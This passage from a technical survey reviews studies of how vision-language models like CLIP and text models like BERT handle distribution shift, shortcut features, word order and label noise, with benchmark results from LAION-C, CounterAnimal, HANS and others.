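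In the controlled mixtures of Kempf and colleagues, adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy on unseen sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%. Variety in other styles therefore closed a little over 40% of the gap between training on no sketches and training on sketches of the tested classes.

They also tested compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise a familiar class in a familiar style when the two have not appeared together in training. An example is recognising a sketch of a pangolin after training on photographs of pangolins and sketches of other animals. When the training data included sketches of objects that were not answer options in the test, accuracy on the tested classes rose to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap.

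This suggests a way to reconcile the two studies of LAION. The 2023 pruning removed the sketches closest to the test images but left millions of other drawings, from which CLIP could learn what drawings are like. The other study removed all clear renditions, so CLIP could no longer learn this from them. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation of the 2023 result, though they add that other factors could have contributed.

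Such recombination is unreliable. When the training sketches showed some of the classes offered as answers, accuracy on the remaining classes was only 28.1%, slightly lower than when training included no sketches. The model may have learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows an object it has already seen in sketches. The result was extreme for quick doodles, where the model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles but only 1.7% of those from other classes.

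### How often a concept has to appear

The dispute about sketches concerns style, but training data can also lack particular objects. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the concepts in zero-shot tasks are new to the model.

"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" (2024) takes 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects but also scenes and activities, and counts how often each occurs in five public training collections. An image–caption pair counts only if the caption names the concept and an image-tagging model detects it in the picture. Checking both matters because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and caption had no concept in common.

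They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP's accuracy, the pattern was roughly

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of matching pairs and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in examples thus brings the same gain. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds 5 points, the next 5 points take another 90,000 examples and the 5 after that another 900,000.

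The relation between concept frequency and accuracy could be a side effect of similarity, since a common concept is also more likely to have training pictures that resemble the test pictures. Udandarao and colleagues used the method of Mayilvahanan and colleagues to remove the 50 million LAION pictures most similar to the test sets, and trained CLIP on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial image–caption pairs.

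The evidence is still correlational, because nobody changed the frequency of a concept while keeping everything else fixed. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. For example, a model has to tell a wormsnake from other small brown snakes, while "dog" covers a large and distinctive group. The plotted curves average over many concepts, so they give little information about any single one.

More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. Concept frequencies were strongly correlated across collections (coefficients of 0.63 to 0.97), so collecting data from another part of the web may not help much. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger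 models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose. Larger models may therefore need fewer examples of a concept, although the comparison doesn't separate model size from training data.

### LAION-C: distortions made to be new

Researchers can make test pictures that the web is unlikely to contain, instead of removing pictures from the training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this for synthetic shifts. The kinds of noise, blur and compression in ImageNet-C are easy to find in LAION, so *LAION-C* uses six stranger distortions, each at five strengths.

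They took photographs from ImageNet's validation set and grouped them into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Applying each distortion at five strengths produced 131,040 test pictures. They tested 58 vision models and, in a laboratory, 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives the best results for each distortion, averaged over the strengths.

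| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photographs of similar colour replace its tiles | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Areas shift sideways and the colour channels separate | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured lines replace the original detail | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | Up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars cover it | 40.4% | 81.0% |
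| Stickers | Up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover it | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 63.4% | 98.6% |

People and models scored similarly on the first three distortions, but models were far ahead on the other three. Averaged over all six, the best model scored 67.5% and the average person 47.0%. Averaging the best person's score on each distortion gives 55.2%. Two chatbots from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the pictures.

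Li and colleagues offer some evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar. They measured each dataset's distance from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard way to compare two collections of pictures, computed here from CLIP features. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that models do worse on LAION-C, but, as with OODBench, difficulty is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity. The distances suggest that the distortions are less familiar than blur, but don't show that they are absent from LAION. The glitch effect, for example, was inspired by a public program, so similar pictures probably exist online.

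### What the best models were trained on

The two highest-scoring models, EVA-G (67.5%) and EVA02-L (66.8%), were not zero-shot CLIP models. Their developers pretrained them by masked image modelling, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of each picture, much as BERT predicts masked words. For this they used collections that Li and colleagues describe only as merged datasets of 30 and 38 million pictures. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled ImageNet pictures. The best model built on CLIP scored 57.8%, still just above the best human result. Its developers pretrained it on OpenAI's CLIP data but also fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

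This matters for the coverage objection in two ways. The models were already familiar with the underlying photographs and classes from ImageNet, so LAION-C tests new distortions of a familiar kind of picture. Li and colleagues also suggest, as a possible explanation, that masked training prepared EVA for partly covered pictures, even if its training included no stickers or coloured stars.

Results from another model in the comparison give the idea mixed support. BEiT-v2-L also learned by masked image modelling, but only from ImageNet pictures. It scored 43.8% on stickers, compared with 24.6% for a larger CLIP-based model pretrained on 2 billion LAION image-text pairs. On geometric shapes it scored only 11.8%, compared with 64.4% for the CLIP-based model. Masked image modelling may therefore help when stickers cover part of an image but not when geometric shapes do.

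A model may score well on pictures of covered objects without recognising the objects. At the strongest setting, stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use what is left of the background, such as water around a boat. Models and people also made rather different mistakes. Their agreement was between about 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures.

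LAION-C therefore answers the objection only in part. It is good evidence that large vision models can cope with some distortions that probably weren't in their training data. It doesn't show that CLIP generalises from photographs to drawings, because it contains no drawings and the models that did best on it were trained differently from CLIP.

Coverage also made a large difference on LAION-C. Li and colleagues took the CLIP-based model that had been weak on stickers and fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures altered with the benchmark's own distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. They think it probably learned tricks specific to these distortions, but the result shows that the distorted pictures held much information that the model could not use before fine-tuning.

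## What makes a representation good, and where it relies on shortcuts

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model recognises an animal by its shape or by its usual background. Researchers therefore also examine the model's representation $f(x)$ of an input $x$. One measure of its quality is the accuracy of linear probes across many tasks. Another is few-shot transfer, the accuracy of a probe trained on only a few labelled examples per class. A third is stability under changes that leave the right answer the same, such as a new background. If $t$ makes such a change and $h$ is a classifier on top of the representation, stability is the probability that the prediction stays the same:

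$$S=\Pr\big[h(f(t(x)))=h(f(x))\big]$$

A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, so stability means little without accuracy.

### Why the measures can disagree

A test in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses pairs of similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. In the training pictures, each animal appears on only one background, for instance ptarmigans on snow and prairie chickens on grass. The test pictures show each animal on both backgrounds.

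Suppose a representation has two features. The first describes the bird and averages 1 for ptarmigans and −1 for prairie chickens. The second describes the background and averages 2 for snow and −2 for grass. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe for the training pictures gives the background twice the weight of the bird, so its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+4}{\sqrt5}\right)\approx 98.7\%\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-4}{\sqrt5}\right)\approx 9.0\%$$

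on the usual and the swapped backgrounds. A representation with only the bird feature would give 84% on both. It would look worse in an ordinary probe test and much better in a test of stability. The training pictures share the blame, though. If both birds appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the best probe would ignore the background and also score 84%.

When Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven natural distribution shifts fell slightly. The training changed only how the classifier used the features, which stayed fixed.

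Encoders can also rank differently in few-shot transfer than with a probe trained on all the labels. Among the encoders other than CLIP, BiT-M, a ResNet trained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best with 16 examples per class. With all the labels, an ImageNet model called Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 beat BiT-M by almost 5% on average. The choice of tasks may explain part of the reversal, since the few-shot average covers 20 datasets and the full-label average covers 27.

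### CLIP's linear probes

Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes to fine-tuning for comparing encoders. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but it changes the representation, so it can hide what the encoder did not learn in pretraining. They tested 66 models on 27 datasets, which required 1,782 probes.

Radford and colleagues first tested CLIP on 12 datasets that other researchers had chosen, to avoid picking tests that suited it. The small CLIP models did worse than BiT-M on these, but the best CLIP model beat the best earlier model by an average of 2.6%. Radford and colleagues thought the 12 datasets favoured tasks close to ImageNet, so they added others, including reading text in pictures, recognising facial emotions and guessing where a photograph was taken. On the wider set, CLIP's lead grew to 5%, and SimCLRv2, which learns from pictures without labels, moved from behind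 BiT-M to ahead of it. The wider set is a better test of general usefulness, but CLIP's developers selected the additions.

CLIP's features outperformed those of EfficientNet-L2 on 21 of the 27 datasets. The largest gains were in reading text, recognising places and recognising actions in videos. EfficientNet-L2 was ahead on ImageNet and the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and slightly ahead on detecting tumours and counting objects.

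On German traffic signs, a probe on CLIP's features scored 14.7% higher than one on the features of a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs, so distinguishing a stop sign from a speed limit sign doesn't reduce the training loss. The network may therefore give both signs almost the same vector, and a probe can't recover a difference the network has discarded. The captions used to train CLIP can name the signs separately. Radford and colleagues suggest this only as a possible explanation. CLIP may also have been trained on more pictures of signs, so a direct test would be to give ImageNet's signs separate labels and retrain the network.

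Zero-shot CLIP was weak on the same traffic signs. Its image features evidently contained distinctions that were missed when images were matched to class names. Matching to names works much better on some tasks than others. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled examples per class a probe trained on the same features needs to match zero-shot CLIP. The median was 5.4, but the estimates ranged from less than one, for flowers and for satellite pictures, to 184.

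### What robust models have inside

Crabbé and colleagues examined the final representations of 39 models to look for properties that distinguish robust models from others. The models included CLIP models trained on web collections, the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

One such property was the presence of outlier features, components of the vector that are far larger than the rest. Researchers had previously reported them only in language models and other transformers. To detect them, Crabbé and colleagues used kurtosis. For a vector $h$ with $d$ components, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

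$$K(h)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The fourth power makes extreme components dominate the sum. Normally distributed components have a kurtosis of about 3. If 511 components follow a standard normal distribution and one more has the value 10, the kurtosis rises to about 16.

They also looked for privileged directions, which are combinations of features with an unusually large influence on the class scores. Finally, they counted how many human concepts each model encodes, using 63,305 pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as "street", "flower" or "metal". They counted a concept as encoded if a single direction in the representation separated pictures with and without it at an average precision of at least 0.9.

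| Models | Robust to ImageNet shifts | Outlier features | Privileged direction | Encoded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on web collections | Yes | In most | Strong | Many |
| The same, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Partly | No | Weaker | Fewer |
| CLIP trained on ImageNet-Captions | No | No | Present | Many in two of three versions |
| Classifiers trained on ImageNet | No | No | No | Fewer |

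Only outlier features were exclusive to robust models. Finding them suggests that a model is robust, but their absence is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the fine-tuned models kept some robustness without them. The number of concepts a model encodes doesn't separate robust from non-robust models and seems to depend on the training text. Models trained on the titles of ImageNet pictures, with or without descriptions, encoded many concepts, but adding the tags reduced the number almost to that of an ordinary classifier.

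Outlier features could be useful in practice because detecting them requires no shifted test data. But Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large, varied training data produce both these features and the robustness, so the features may be a by-product.

The concept counts also give some evidence on whether different models converge on similar representations. Depending on the architecture, 237 to 516 concepts appeared in all three of a zero-shot CLIP model, its fine-tuned version and an ImageNet classifier, while 77 to 105 appeared only in the zero-shot model. The overlap with the classifier is better evidence of convergence than the overlap with the fine-tuned model, because the classifier was trained separately and the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one. It shows that different training can produce many of the same concepts, but not that the models arrange them in the same way.

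### Features that respond to pictures and words

In most of the CLIP models that Crabbé and colleagues tested, a direction encoded more than ten concepts on average, so a single direction can be hard to interpret. Some units have a clearer meaning. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to one concept in several forms. One unit in the image encoder responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to pictures containing the written word "spider".

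Such features help a model connect a drawing, a photograph and a name, but they may also explain why writing in a picture misleads CLIP. OpenAI's researchers put a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, according to HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021). A feature that responds equally to a thing and to its written name doesn't indicate which of them is in the picture. Goh and colleagues confirmed the effect with linear probes as well as in zero-shot use, so the weakness isn't limited to the step that matches pictures with captions.

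Units of this kind don't require joint training on pictures and captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports units that respond to particular image content in a transformer pretrained only on text. Changing their activity could remove a concept from the model's captions, so the units affected its output. This is further evidence of partial convergence, since learning from text alone produced features that the model could also use for images.

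### Backgrounds as shortcuts

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested whether CLIP relies on the backgrounds of animal photographs. They collected pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder, trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the background where the model was most accurate into an easy group, and those with the background where it was least accurate into a hard group. The test set, CounterAnimal, has 45 animal classes and about 13,000 photographs.

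This model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Other models also did worse on the hard group:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 11 |
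| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9 |
| Classifier, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10 |
| Classifier, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these shortcuts. However, they chose the photographs using a CLIP model's errors, which favours that result, much as ImageNet-A was built using a ResNet-50's errors. The difference is also small between some models with similar accuracy on the easy group. For example, the ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B have almost the same accuracy as each other on both groups. It is safer to conclude that CLIP is not generally more robust than ImageNet models, and that several CLIP models share the same weaknesses even when their training data differ.

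The hard photographs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the background, for example because the animals stand in less typical positions. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut the animals out with a segmentation program and put them on plain grey. If the background caused the whole difference, accuracy should then have been equal for the two groups. For CLIP with a ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They used the correct label to choose the best cut-out, but a method without the label gave nearly the same gap, 8.8 points. Backgrounds therefore seem to explain a little under half of the difference.

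Placing the same birds on different backgrounds avoids this problem. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds against water but 70.1% against land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% against land and 90.5% against water. These composite images look less natural than CounterAnimal's photographs, but they show more clearly that the background matters. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) extends this design to 33 classes of animals and objects, using the same list of backgrounds for each class.

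### When contrastive training fails to help

These results may seem to contradict the theory of Xue and colleagues, in which contrastive training gave a cow more weight than the grass behind it. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same mathematical setting but let the background be more prominent. For pictures with a mismatched background, they show that CLIP's error rate is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where

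$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_s^2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the animal feature, $\mu$ and $\sigma_s$ are the average strength and spread of the background feature, and $p$ is the share of training pictures in which the animal and background match. The result holds when $p$ is close to 1 and $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma^2+2)/2$.

If $\sigma=1$, $p\approx1$ and $\sigma_s\approx0$, then $\kappa$ is 0.5 when $\mu=1$, as in the earlier example of cows on sand. This matches the 69% accuracy found there. If $\mu=2$ instead, $\kappa$ is −0.5 and accuracy is at most about 31%. So whether contrastive training helps depends on how prominent the misleading feature is.

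Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which 80% of each class shared a background colour. In one version the captions named only the object, and in another they also named the background colour. Neither version made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did. This counts against the idea that mentioning the background in captions is enough for robustness, although fine-tuning on nine classes is weak evidence about pretraining on varied captions.

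### Larger and newer models

Larger CLIP models and those trained on strictly filtered data lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal. More data alone made little difference. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, switching the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

*From What to How* (2025) also finds that larger CLIP models consistently do better. The study looked for internal features that contributed more strongly than expected to confident predictions, and identified more than 220 failures involving ambiguous names, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in pictures, and misleading visual features. CLIP handled misleading visual features better than linear classifiers did, but was much worse with ambiguous names and writing. More detailed prompts helped, particularly with writing.

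Chatbots built on CLIP's image encoder inherit some of the problem. When Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.5 a choice of 20 classes, it scored 40.1% on CounterAnimal's easy group and 30.1% on the hard one. The 10-point drop is smaller than for many CLIP models, but it is a quarter of LLaVA's accuracy on the easy group.

LLaVA did better on the misleading-background part of another benchmark, ImageNet-D. Rubinstein and colleagues list its score as 73.3%, compared with 17.6% for CLIP with a ViT-L/14, but the LLaVA figure comes from another study, so the conditions may have differed. Cutting the objects out of their backgrounds raised CLIP's score to 68.0% when the correct label guided the choice of cut-out, and to 60.4% when it did not. Much of CLIP's failure on these pictures therefore came from the backgrounds.

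### Word order and relations

A caption can also mislead a model that recognises every object in the picture. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". The two captions have the same bag of words, meaning they contain the same words if order is ignored.

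The test set has 23,937 items about relations and 28,748 about attributes. Each item has one picture and two captions, so guessing scores 50%. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations such as "behind", 61% on verbs and 62% on attributes, such as telling "the crouched cat and the open door" from "the open cat and the crouched door". Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs, and it gave a probability of 81% to a caption that described the grass as eating.

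CLIP's training task helps explain these scores. To match a picture of a horse eating grass with its caption, a model usually needs only the words "horse" and "grass", because hardly any batch also contains a caption with the roles reversed. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of captions in two standard collections, most models still found the right picture or caption almost as often as before. Ignoring word order is therefore a shortcut that works in training and on the usual tests.

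They then fine-tuned CLIP on batches that also contained very similar pictures and wrong captions made by reordering the words of the right ones. This considerably improved its results on attributes and relations. Some of the improvement could come from learning which captions sound odd, since the model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture. That explanation is less plausible for pairs like "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog", where both captions make sense.

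## BERT and text classifiers under distribution shift

Developers usually fine-tune BERT on labelled texts from one source, such as film reviews. Texts that differ in topic, style or genre are then OOD relative to the fine-tuning data. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) split or paired seven datasets to create such shifts.

| Task | Datasets | What differs between training and test |
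|---|---|---|
| Judge sentiment | SST-2, IMDb | Short reviews by film critics, long ones by ordinary viewers |
| Judge sentiment | Yelp | American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese restaurants |
| Predict a star rating | Amazon | Kinds of clothing, music, films |
| Rate the similarity of two sentences | STS-B | Different sources of news and captions |
| Answer questions about an article | ReCoRD | CNN or Daily Mail |
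| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | MNLI | Telephone calls, face-to-face talk, letters |

They tested thirteen models. The older ones included a bag-of-words model and several networks built on word2vec or GloVe, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. The newer ones were BERT and its relatives, including RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained on more text.

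An LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word) was trained on image captions to rate how similar two sentences are. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the correct ones on other image captions, but only 0.38 on video captions. RoBERTa scored 0.94 on both. A BERT model trained on telephone speech classified 81.4% of telephone examples correctly, 82.3% of those from letters and 80.8% of those from face-to-face talk. Pretraining did not always prevent a loss. When RoBERTa was trained on headlines, its correlation fell from 0.91 on headlines to 0.76 on another set of news sentences.

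A model's score can also drop because the new test set is harder. A BERT model trained on CNN articles scored 6.6 points lower on Daily Mail articles, but one trained on the Daily Mail also scored higher on CNN, so the Daily Mail questions are probably harder. Robustness is easier to compare between models with similar ID accuracy. After training on IMDb, an LSTM scored 89.9% on IMDb and 63.7% on SST-2, a convolutional network scored 91.0% and 83.0%, and BERT scored 91.8% and 87.6%. BERT therefore has higher effective robustness than the other two under this shift.

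### Model size and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT did not have smaller gaps between ID and OOD scores. They also found that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could hurt robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT. More diverse pretraining data seemed to help, since RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT, although the two models differ in more than the amount of data.

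Hendrycks and colleagues caution that the quantity of training text can't fully explain BERT's greater robustness. GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion, yet the models built on GloVe were much less robust. The researchers suggest that data diversity and self-supervised training may each explain part of the difference. GloVe and BERT also have very different designs, so this comparison can't separate those causes.

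In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used 14 datasets to examine size and data more systematically. A model is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer labelled examples to reach the same ID accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested whether such models are also more robust, as they might be if they have had less opportunity to learn quirks of the labelled data. They trained models on subsets of different sizes and compared their OOD scores at equal ID scores. Each of the changes below made models more sample-efficient, but the effect on average robustness depended on the task.

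| Change | Inference between sentences | Sentiment | Finding answers in a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | Little effect | More robust | Little effect |
| More pretraining text, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens | More robust | More robust | Little effect |
| Fine-tuning with the task worded as a prompt | More robust with few examples | More robust with few examples | Not tested |

The benefit of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 labelled examples for natural language inference and 130 for sentiment. Zero-shot use, without labelled examples, brought no extra robustness either, as BERT and a version of GPT-3 were on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning. CLIP's zero-shot advantage on images therefore did not appear in these text tasks.

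In one exception to the averages, larger BERT models were less robust when trained on SST-2's single sentences and tested on IMDb's long reviews. Greater size raised accuracy on the short texts but did not help the models classify the longer ones.

### Judging by shared words

A model's accuracy can be stable across genres because it relies on a shortcut that works in all of them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for such a shortcut in models trained on MNLI. Each MNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", but doesn't imply it.

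Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers three versions of the shortcut:

| A model accepts any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
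| A complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

BERT was almost always right on the half of the pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise. On the other half, it usually scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

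Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the word-overlap version and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any inference dataset written by crowd workers in the same way would have this imbalance. If so, BERT's steady accuracy on telephone calls and letters is weak evidence that it understands the sentences, because word overlap would predict the answer in both genres.

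The problem seems to be mainly in the fine-tuning data. Earlier research had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, but MNLI rarely requires that distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS and slightly better on MNLI itself. But it did not always generalize to sentence types missing from the added data. In one test it got every passive sentence pair wrong when the hypothesis did follow, probably because the hypothesis didn't follow in any of the passive pairs added to its training data.

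People also make mistakes on HANS. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on the entailment and non-entailment halves, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

### The same training, different behaviour

A single fine-tuning run can give a poor idea of how BERT behaves on HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

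In "BERTs of a feather do not generalize together", all 100 fine-tuned BERT models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. The paper suggests that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. These models do not follow the usual linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, and a difference between two architectures based on one run of each could easily be due to chance.

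### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked why pretraining helps at all on such tests. They averaged five runs per model. They also used PAWS, the test of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, for which they trained the models on pairs of questions from the website Quora.

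| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | Quora (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's smaller design, not pretrained | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, smaller | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, larger | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Larger models and additional pretraining text clearly helped on HANS, but neither helped much on PAWS. In most of the comparisons by Hendrycks and Liu, larger models did not clearly help.

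Tu and colleagues propose that pretrained models learn more from rare counterexamples. Among MNLI's 393,000 training examples, they counted 727 in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. To test this explanation, they removed non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steeply, and after they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models did little better than guessing. Removing the same number of examples at random left accuracy unchanged.

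This is good evidence that pretraining made the models better at learning from the few examples that contradict the shortcut, but did not teach them to reject it on their own. An ordinary test score barely reflects this learning. If such examples are as rare in the test set as in training, a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than 0.2 percentage points.

It also takes longer to learn from them. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ID score levels off would therefore get a less robust model.

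The Quora data contain only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, and these are harder to learn from. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and small differences in word order can change the answer. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while on PAWS it rose slowly to around 90%. Training on several related datasets at once improved results on the challenging examples, mainly because the models generalised better from the rare counterexamples.

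### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, studied noisy training data instead of unfamiliar test texts. They reversed some training labels in SST-2 and IMDb, for example marking a positive review as negative, and left the test labels correct.

| Model | Correct labels | 30% reversed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
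| Average of word2vec vectors | 80.8% | 80.5% | 0.2 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.3% | 82.9% | 3.3 |
| BERT, larger | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 94.9% | 88.7% | 6.2 |
| BERT, smaller | 91.4% | 80.4% | 11.0 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 90.8% | 72.9% | 17.9 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers are less robust to noisy labels than simpler models. The transformers lost more accuracy than the LSTM, but the two larger ones were still the most accurate models in the table. The paper's summary understates the transformers' performance by reporting 80.4% accuracy at this noise level, which is the smaller BERT's result alone. The experiment does show that robustness to new kinds of text does not guarantee stability under label noise, at least in sentiment classification.

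### Harder shifts and prompted models

Some of the early tests may have been too easy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assembled 13 OOD datasets for eight language tasks in *GLUE-X*, but Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that researchers mostly chose such datasets for their popularity. SST and IMDb, a common pair, both consist of film reviews and are very similar in content. T5, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb, so the supposed shift did not lower its score. IMDb is also easier in that it has no neutral reviews.

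Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS, with one in-distribution dataset and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets for each of five tasks. They looked for OOD datasets that came from different sources, had dissimilar content and caused large drops in accuracy. A T5 model scored 47.4% on one of these OOD datasets, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier.

They then varied model size, training time, the number of examples and the number of trainable parameters. OOD scores mostly rose linearly with ID scores. On one inference dataset, however, accuracy first fell and then rose as MNLI accuracy improved, perhaps because models learn shortcuts before they learn the task properly. In toxic comment detection, models with higher ID accuracy were less accurate on comments that an algorithm had altered to mislead classifiers. None of five methods for improving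 robustness consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning.

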